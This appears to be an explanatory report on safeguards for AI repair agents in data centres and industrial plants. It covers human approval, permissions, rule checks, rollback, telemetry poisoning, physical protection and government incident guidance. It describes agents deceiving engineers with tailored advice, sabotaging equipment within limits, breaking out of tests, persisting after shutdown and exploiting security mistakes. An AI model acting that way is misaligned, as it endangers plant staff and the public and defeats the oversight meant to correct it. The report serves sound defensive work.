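The agencies also insist on emergency access, because strict controls could endanger people if staff can't reach the equipment during a crisis. This access creates a risk for advisory designs, because a tired engineer might let the agent use the emergency account to save time during a bad outage, giving it control of the plant.

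### What advice alone is worth

An agent that can only advise keeps much of its value, because agents are often better at finding faults than at fixing them. The models in R2Act usually named the right service but then often proposed an invalid repair. Those in Incident-Arena often changed things they should have left alone. An advisory agent can't make such a change, and an engineer can accept its diagnosis but reject the repair it proposes. The agent can also search manuals, plan an outage, put the steps of a repair in order and draft the request for approval.

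Some of this work isn't urgent. CISA and its partners give a fictional example of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. With that much warning, waiting a day for a human decision does almost no harm.

Fast repair matters more in the cloud than in a plant. SRE-Marathon had about sixty faults in an hour, so one person approving every repair would have had about a minute for each. That test was deliberately extreme, but even in an ordinary outage, users have to wait while the agent waits for approval. In a plant, controllers and interlocks respond to the fastest events, and many repairs have to wait for a planned outage anyway.

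Trial and error also becomes slower. In SREGym, Stratus with Claude Sonnet often recovered from a wrong diagnosis by trying again, averaging 3.8 attempts in those cases. If each attempt had to wait ten minutes for approval, the repair would take about 38 minutes longer. An advisory agent can't repair anything when nobody is available. A pumping station that fails at night might stay out of service until a technician arrives, even if it only needs a restart.

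Operators also need time to read the agent's advice. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI add to operators' mental load and distract them, and can lead to further mistakes. An agent that reports too many doubtful faults could leave staff less able to deal with real ones.

### How a bad recommendation gets approved

A technician who trusts a bad recommendation from the agent can carry it out using permissions the agent lacks. Interlocks and separate safety systems may still prevent the worst outcomes, but they won't stop a repair that slowly wears out a pump.

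Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a computer's output without checking it properly. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. All had reliable instruments, and some also had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention but was sometimes wrong. When the computer failed to prompt them, these students missed more events than students without it. They also often followed its wrong prompts even though the instruments contradicted them.

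Plant engineers may not do much better than students in a simulator. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, as happens in an outage.

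Approval adds little protection if the engineer sees only what the agent saw. If a faulty sensor misled the agent, the same reading on the engineer's screen will seem to confirm the advice. CISA and its partners therefore suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or their own senses. An engineer who approves a compressor repair from home can't hear that the machine is running normally, as someone standing beside it might.

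The agencies also suggest that operators ask for clear documentation of how the AI reached its conclusion. They consider it an open question whether current methods of explaining AI decisions are good enough for OT. An explanation can also make bad advice more convincing, especially if the agent wrote it to deceive.

An agent with harmful aims would need to fool the engineer only rarely, and could gain the staff's trust by giving good advice the rest of the time. Measuring how often engineers catch the agent's accidental mistakes wouldn't show how often they would catch a recommendation designed to get past them. Griffin and colleagues found a similar problem with automated monitors, whose miss rate depended heavily on how the researchers had prepared the attacks.

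Human approval can make sabotage easier to deny. The controller would record the change as the technician's, so an investigator might blame the technician. CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI system's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from any person's. If the plant also links each recommendation to the change that followed, an investigator can see whether a series of bad repairs began with the agent's advice.

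### Whether people could run the plant by hand

Staff need practice diagnosing faults to recognise bad advice, and they get less practice if an agent does most of the diagnosis. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

Many industrial security practitioners already don't know whether their plants could run by hand for long. The SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity staff, asked 696 of them whether their critical operations could do so for more than 48 hours. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that only 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know.

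These are respondents' own estimates, and the survey's sponsors included companies that sell security tools for industrial networks. The results also don't show that AI has weakened anyone's skills. If a plant's advisory agent failed, the ordinary controls would keep working, so the plant wouldn't have to switch to manual operation. But staff might need to run it by hand if they could no longer trust the controllers, for example after discovering that they had loaded harmful programs onto them on the agent's advice.

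Security leaders were more confident in a separate SANS survey. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that every leader who answered expected the plant to keep running if an attacker fully compromised the company's office IT, and 62% expected it to run temporarily on manual controls. The results aren't directly comparable because the two groups answered different questions and SANS did not say how many leaders took part. However, the leaders required plant managers and front-line staff, who would have to run the process by hand, to attend only 58% of the practice exercises.

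A few people hold much of the necessary knowledge. In the main survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe risk. A repair agent could make the veterans' knowledge available to others, but it could also give a company an excuse not to train successors.

Practice may speed recovery. Hinton reports that 27% of all respondents expected to restore their most critical site within a day of an attack. The figure was 46% among organisations that tested their plans at least once a year and included control systems in their plans for continuing business after a disaster. These are estimates too, and organisations that test regularly may be better prepared in other ways.

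### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of some of these systems. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

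Many repair agents may fall outside this category. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, calls it a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions, including being intended as a safety component. An agent that plans routine pump maintenance might not qualify, but one that monitors water pressure for danger probably would, since the Act's introductory text gives pressure monitoring as an example.

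Giving a person the final decision doesn't automatically take an agent out of the high-risk category. The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, including those that don't materially influence decisions. A vendor would find it hard to argue that an agent has no such influence if engineers usually follow its advice.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, make it log events automatically and design it so that people can oversee it. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to override its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely on it too much. A company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a plant that left approvals to an untrained night-shift worker would probably break the rules. The company must also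 monitor how the system performs and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The new date for AI in critical infrastructure is 2 December 2027. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products already covered by EU product-safety laws, such as pressure equipment. Until those dates, the AI Act's high-risk rules don't require operators to give the person approving an agent's repairs any particular training or authority.

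## Checking, limiting and reversing the agent's actions

An operator who wants faster repairs than an advisory agent allows can let the agent make changes itself. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 sources on running networks and IT systems. It found fairly strong evidence that agents can look things up and diagnose faults, but much less evidence that the safeguards are adequate once an agent can change a configuration or run a repair.

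Governments advise caution until that evidence exists. In May 2026, Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on AI agents. They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency (quoted by the AI company TinyFish).

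Suppose a server room in a data centre is slowly warming. A repair agent finds that a cooling pump is moving too little water and proposes raising the pump's speed from 60% to 80% of its maximum. The operator can restrict what the agent's account may change, check the proposal against rules and current readings, make the change in small, reversible steps, and deny the agent access to protective equipment.

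### Narrow permissions

The most restricted account that would still let the agent make this repair could read every sensor in the cooling system but change only one pump's speed setting. The agent could not use it to switch off an alarm or rewrite the controller's program.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, also included in the SREGym tests, that divides these permissions among several agents. One agent detects failures and another diagnoses them, and neither can run commands that change the system under repair. A third agent carries out repairs and a fourth undoes them, and only one of these two can work at a time. Agents that can't make changes therefore do most of the reading. But the repair agent acts on the diagnosis it receives, so a wrong diagnosis can still lead to a harmful change.

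Bilal and colleagues recommend that operators define each level of autonomy by which tools an agent may use to read, which it may use to write, and which checks it cannot bypass. At one level, for example, an agent might be able to draft a change but not apply it. Each level would also set a budget for actions and require that records be kept and that changes can be rolled back.

A separate program can enforce such permissions. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) describes a server that intercepts each tool call and allows or blocks it based on the agent's identity, the requested capability and the type of resource. The server does not consider the model's reasoning, so the model cannot get a call approved by giving a persuasive explanation. The server also keeps a record of refusals, and in a demonstration with a real language model, it locked the agent out for 300 seconds after the third one.

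That lockout would slow an intruder, but it could also ruin a legitimate repair. The faults in SRE-Marathon lasted four to twelve minutes, so an agent that tried the wrong tool three times could lose all the time it had to fix the fault. Narrow permissions also rule out some repairs. An agent that can change only one pump's speed has to call someone if the problem is a blocked filter or another pump.

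Nor do narrow permissions stop an agent from misusing the one it needs, for example by slowing the pump down.

### A check against rules and current readings

A checker needs the plant's rules and the machine's current state, as well as the command, to judge the new speed. The rules for this pump might cap its speed at 90%, require the inlet valve to be open, and require a technician's approval if the flow sensor is unreliable.

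ADMITBench shows in detail how such a check could work. The agent has to submit its proposal as a structured record that gives the action, the diagnosis, the evidence, the checks already made, the agent's authority and a way to reverse the change. Ordinary software then applies five tests, without using another language model to judge the proposal. The last column shows how each test might stop the pump repair.

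| Test | What it examines | A reason to reject the pump repair |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Whether the record is complete and matches the plant's description | It names a pump that doesn't exist |
| Evidence | Whether the readings are valid and current | The flow reading is an hour old |
| Hazard | Whether the proposal takes account of the relevant danger | It ignores the risk of running the pump with its inlet closed |
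| Admissibility | Whether the agent has the authority and has followed procedure | The agent may only give advice |
| Consequences | Whether rules or a simulation predict a safe outcome | Water pressure would exceed its limit after ten minutes |

Misra and colleagues don't let a good result on one test make up for failing another. Let hₜ be 1 if a proposal fails test t and 0 if it passes. The proposal is eligible only if

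H = max(h₀, h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) = 0.

Eligible proposals then receive a score from 0 to 1, but under Misra and colleagues' rule a dangerous proposal receives none. Evidence quality and understanding of the hazard each count for 15% of the score, admissibility for 20%, physical consequences for 30% and usefulness for 20%. With this weighted average alone, a proposal that scored zero for physical consequences and full marks for everything else would get 0.70 and might look acceptable.

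Some of the rules would make it harder for an agent to get around the check. Poor evidence can reduce the agent's authority, but the agent can't increase it by reporting that it needs more. The plant's engineers fix how far ahead the software checks for harmful consequences, so the agent can't shorten that period to exclude a delayed effect.

In ADMITBench, the agent can pass by proposing to wait, verify a reading or refer the problem to a person when the plant's rules call for it. This avoids rewarding reckless repairs, but the server room keeps getting warmer during the delay. Misra and colleagues have published no results for any model, so nobody knows yet how many good repairs ADMITBench would block. They designed it to evaluate proposals offline, and it is not ready to guard a working plant. Its verdicts also depend on rules that people write, so if an engineer enters the wrong pressure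 limit, the software will enforce it every time.

Control engineers have an older method for supervising a live controller that they can't fully verify. In a Simplex architecture, the advanced controller runs only while a trusted program can keep the process safe or hand control to a simpler, verified controller. A later version, Black-Box Simplex, works even when nobody can inspect how the advanced controller decides, so it suits a language model. But the method keeps the process safe only if the fallback controller works and takes over early enough.

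### When the telemetry is false

Both the agent and the checker rely on telemetry, which an attacker may be able to influence. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* demonstrates a fully automated attack that manipulates telemetry to steer repair agents into harmful decisions and requires no prior knowledge of the target. The survey *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the agents sometimes compromised the systems they were supposed to look after.

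Narrow permissions limit the damage from an attack that tricks the agent into fixing a fault that doesn't exist, but they don't prevent it, because the agent uses its permissions in the normal way. Training an agent never to harm its operator might not prevent the attack either, since the agent mistakes the harmful action for a repair.

The researchers' defence, AIOpsShield, cleans the telemetry before the agent reads it. Most telemetry has a predictable structure, and text written by users plays only a minor part in diagnosis, so a filter can treat that text as untrusted without removing much that the agent needs. In the tests, AIOpsShield blocked the attacks, and the agents did their normal work as well as before.

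This safeguard requires unusually few resources, but the tests don't show how well it would work against attackers who had studied it. In a plant, a filter that removes suspicious text will also let through a false flow reading, because the reading is just a number in the right format.

ADMITBench distinguishes data sent over trusted plant channels from out-of-date values, user-typed text and the model's unsupported claims. This stops an agent from vouching for its own evidence, but it doesn't help if someone has tampered with a trusted sensor. In the data centre, the checker could compare the flow meter's reading with the pump motor's power use, which a separate instrument measures.

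### Undoing a repair that made things worse

Stratus treats a repair as a transaction, a group of commands that the system either keeps as a whole or reverses as a whole. Before the first command, the repair agent records the state of the system. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures whether the system is better or worse off. Chen and colleagues define the severity of a state s as

μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L,

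where A is the number of alerts, V is the number of broken service commitments, L is the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights w are positive. A total crash has infinite severity. If severity is no higher than before the repair, the change stays. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the most recent.

In one example, moving work off a machine raises severity from 12 to 18 for a while and then lowers it to 9, so Stratus keeps the change. In another, a bad software version raises severity from 15 to 30, so Stratus undoes the change and severity returns to 15. Because Stratus judges the whole sequence of actions at the end, it allows repairs that temporarily make things worse, as many repairs do.

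Severity at the end of a transaction therefore never exceeds its level before the first transaction. A change that Stratus keeps can't raise severity, and undoing a change returns severity to its previous level. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing a change restores the earlier state exactly.

To satisfy the second assumption, Stratus rejects any action it can't undo or replaces it with one it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. A rule like this might have saved PocketOS's database if it had covered the command the coding agent used.

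Chen and colleagues also tested how much the undo mechanism helped. They ran Stratus with GPT-4o, now an old model, on 13 repair problems from the AIOpsLab test suite, and then removed parts of the mechanism.

| Version of Stratus | Problems solved (of 13) | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoes a failed repair, then tries another | 9 | 13.5 minutes | $0.88 |
| Tries another repair without undoing the first | 3 | 20.4 minutes | $0.93 |
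| Makes one attempt | 2 | 1.2 minutes | $0.16 |

Retrying helped very little unless Stratus first undid the failed repair, probably because each failure left the system harder to fix. Most limits on an agent prevent some successful repairs, but having to undo failed ones made Stratus more useful. With undoing and retrying, an average run took about eleven times as long as a single attempt, and Stratus retried at least five times in more than 30% of problems.

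Thirteen problems are too few to estimate the benefit precisely. On a second suite, ITBench, Stratus solved 9 of 18 problems, but it solved eight of them by restarting components until the artificial fault disappeared. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this might not work on a lasting fault, such as a wrong setting or a failing disk.

The mechanism has a serious weakness as a defence against sabotage, because it reverses only damage that shows up in the severity score. Weakening login security or disabling a backup triggers no alert at first, so Stratus would keep the change. The proof also doesn't cover what users experience during a transaction. In the example with the bad software version, they would face a severity of 30 until the undo finished.

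### When the way back fails

An agent that is good at a task may still be bad at recovering when the task goes wrong. *UndoBench* (2026) tests this with pairs of runs, one normal and one with a fault. In one type of fault, the confirmation of a change is lost, so the agent can't tell whether the change took effect. If the agent sends the change again, the change may take effect twice.

Across 2,880 pairs of runs, each with one normal run and one with a fault, agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs but recovered from the fault in only 39.0% of pairs. Where the agent had completed the normal run, it recovered in 46.7% of pairs. In a small trial on two of the tasks, a script that checked the system's state before acting avoided a needless repeat in all 40 simulated cases. The trial didn't test how well a model would use such a check, but it suggests that operators should give agents a reliable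 way to find out what their last command did.

The records needed for recovery also have to survive a failure. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) describes a system that kept its recovery records in the same process as the agent's other components. When the researchers introduced a fault, the system lost every affected session. Storing the records separately would also help protect them from an agent with harmful aims, provided the agent had no permission to change them.

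### Why rollback suits software better than machinery

Programmers can easily undo an agent's work because version-control software keeps every earlier copy of the code. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that most other kinds of work have nothing similar. When an agent responds to an incident, its actions affect users immediately and are often irreversible. The agent may also depend on outside systems that offer no way to cancel a request.

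Cloud platforms are somewhere in between. Kubernetes continuously adjusts applications to match a written description of how they should be, so restoring the old description is often enough to undo a change, though it won't recall an email or recover a payment. Chen and colleagues admit that perfect undo is difficult even in the cloud, because applications keep their own data and interact with the outside world.

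*Four conditions* cites a scheme that grades actions as idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible. An idempotent action has the same effect however many times the agent repeats it. Setting the pump to 80% is idempotent, but raising it by 20 percentage points isn't. The agent can reverse a change from 60% to 80% by setting the pump back to 60%. If the change has interrupted cooling and warmed the room, the operator can compensate by cooling it again, though some work may be lost. If the pump has cracked, the damage is irreversible because no command can repair it. The same instruction can fall into any of the last three grades, depending on the state of the equipment and how long the change lasts.

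A plant has to stay within safe limits throughout a repair. Stratus can let a service get worse for a few minutes because the service will probably recover, but a pressure spike can burst a pipe in less time.

Making the change in stages reduces this risk. The agent could raise the pump's speed by five points at a time, wait five minutes after each step, and lower it again if vibration increases. This would add 20 minutes to the repair while the room was still too warm. Software engineers often try a change on a small part of the system first, which is called a canary release. Bilal and colleagues recommend this for agents, with conditions that trigger a rollback. But a plant may have only one pump of a certain kind, in which case there is no smaller part to try the change on. Staging also won't catch damage that appears after the agent stops waiting.

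### Protection that the agent cannot change

A pump's motor might have a relay that cuts the power if the current gets too high, and the pipework might have a mechanical relief valve. Neither is controlled through the agent's network. Both respond to a physical condition, so they work the same way whether the cause is an honest mistake, an intruder or an agent with complete knowledge of the plant.

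An engineer can calculate the worst outcome such protection allows. Suppose it acts when pressure reaches P, the pressure can't rise faster than r per second, and the protection takes t seconds to work. The pressure will never exceed

P + rt.

If the protection acts at 8 bar and takes 2 seconds to respond, and the pressure rises by no more than 0.5 bar per second, the pressure will peak at 9 bar at most. A pipe that can safely hold 12 bar will then survive any command the agent sends, but only if the engineer's figures are right and the equipment works.

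A safety instrumented system gives the same kind of assurance for more complicated hazards, as long as it is separate from the controls. An agent with access to both could cause a dangerous condition and disable the protection against it. The protective rules in PLCBench lacked that separation and did not prevent harmful states. The 2017 attack on the Saudi plant shows that intruders do try to take over safety controllers.

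Cloud services can follow the same principle. An operator can keep backups and logs under an account that the agent can't use, so that the agent can't delete the last copy of a database or erase the record of an attempt to do so.

Independent protection has drawbacks too. When the relay stops the pump, the servers may have to shut down, so a saboteur could still cause an outage, though probably an obvious one. The agent also can't repair the protection, so if a safety sensor fails at night, the operator has to send a technician even if the agent has found the fault.

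Protective equipment sometimes fails, so operators also shouldn't let an agent rely on it. Suppose it fails one in every 100 times it is needed. If the plant needs it once every ten years, a dangerous failure will happen about once in a thousand years. If an error-prone agent makes the plant need it every week, one will happen about every two years. Whenever the protection acts after a change made by the agent, an operator could suspend the agent's write permission until someone has found out why.

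### Damage within the limits

Protection of this kind responds when a measurement crosses a threshold, so it can miss slow wear, such as the wear that repeated starts cause in a power plant. Running a pump at 80% speed may be right on a hot afternoon but wear it out over several years. If the bearings last 40,000 hours at 60% speed and 20,000 hours at 80%, a pump run continuously at the higher speed will fail after a little over two years instead of about four and a half, without ever leaving its permitted range.

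The other limits would probably not catch this either. The agent has permission to set the speed, and 80% is below the maximum in the rules. Severity falls because the room gets cooler, so a mechanism like the one in Stratus would keep the change. ADMITBench would flag the change only if its engineers had set it to check effects years ahead and given it a good model of wear.

An operator could give the higher setting an expiry date, so that the pump returned to 60% unless an engineer renewed the setting. This would prompt somebody to look at the pump again. Regular inspections and a separate record of operating hours would help for the same reason. These measures take up staff time that the agent was supposed to save, and the expiry date would provide little protection if engineers renewed the setting without thinking about it.

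### Stopping an agent and starting it again

In October 2026, after several companies' models had broken out of tests that summer, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents in which agents exceed their instructions. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, but say it may also apply to those that deploy them.

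The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition includes unauthorised use of physical actuators, which are devices such as valves and motors. The agencies also ask organisations to set criteria for near-misses, in which an agent could easily have caused an incident but didn't.

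The definition excludes actions that an adversary directed, for example through instructions hidden in text. An agent that acted on planted telemetry would therefore probably count as the victim of an ordinary cyberattack. When a pump stops, the operator may not yet know whether an adversary directed the agent, but has to contain the agent in either case.

NIST, NSA and CISA want operators to be able to block or terminate an agent quickly, and to decide in advance which events should trigger this. They recommend limiting the agent's network access to an approved list where possible and sending its traffic through a monitored gateway. They also tell operators to expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in the operators' security. An agent may therefore well use a permission it was given by accident.

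Stopping the agent doesn't always make the system safe. One of Chen and colleagues' example repairs switches off every copy of a service, updates the service and then starts three copies. If the operator stopped the agent after the first step, the service would stay down. An emergency stop therefore needs something other than the agent to finish the repair or undo it. In a plant, the ordinary controller could return a pump to its last approved speed.

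The agencies advise running agents on single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning systems that the operator discards afterwards. A water company can't discard its pumps, but it can rebuild the computer that runs the agent. The agencies warn that agents may find ways to persist, so the company would also need to inspect anything the agent could have left behind, including saved memories and changes to controller programs.

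*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies want the operator to verify and strengthen the agent's containment before restarting it. They also want senior executives, once informed of the risks, to be more closely involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. While the agent is offline, a utility has to rely on slower repairs by people, so an executive may be under pressure to restart it too soon.

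The agencies also caution against relying only on other AI systems to monitor and restrain an agent. According to Johnson, METR's president told Congress in October that AI companies had come to do almost exactly that when testing their models, because there was too much data for people to read. A plant's operator may be better able to use human reviewers, because an agent that repairs pumps might read millions of measurements a day but change only a few settings, and an engineer could review every change.
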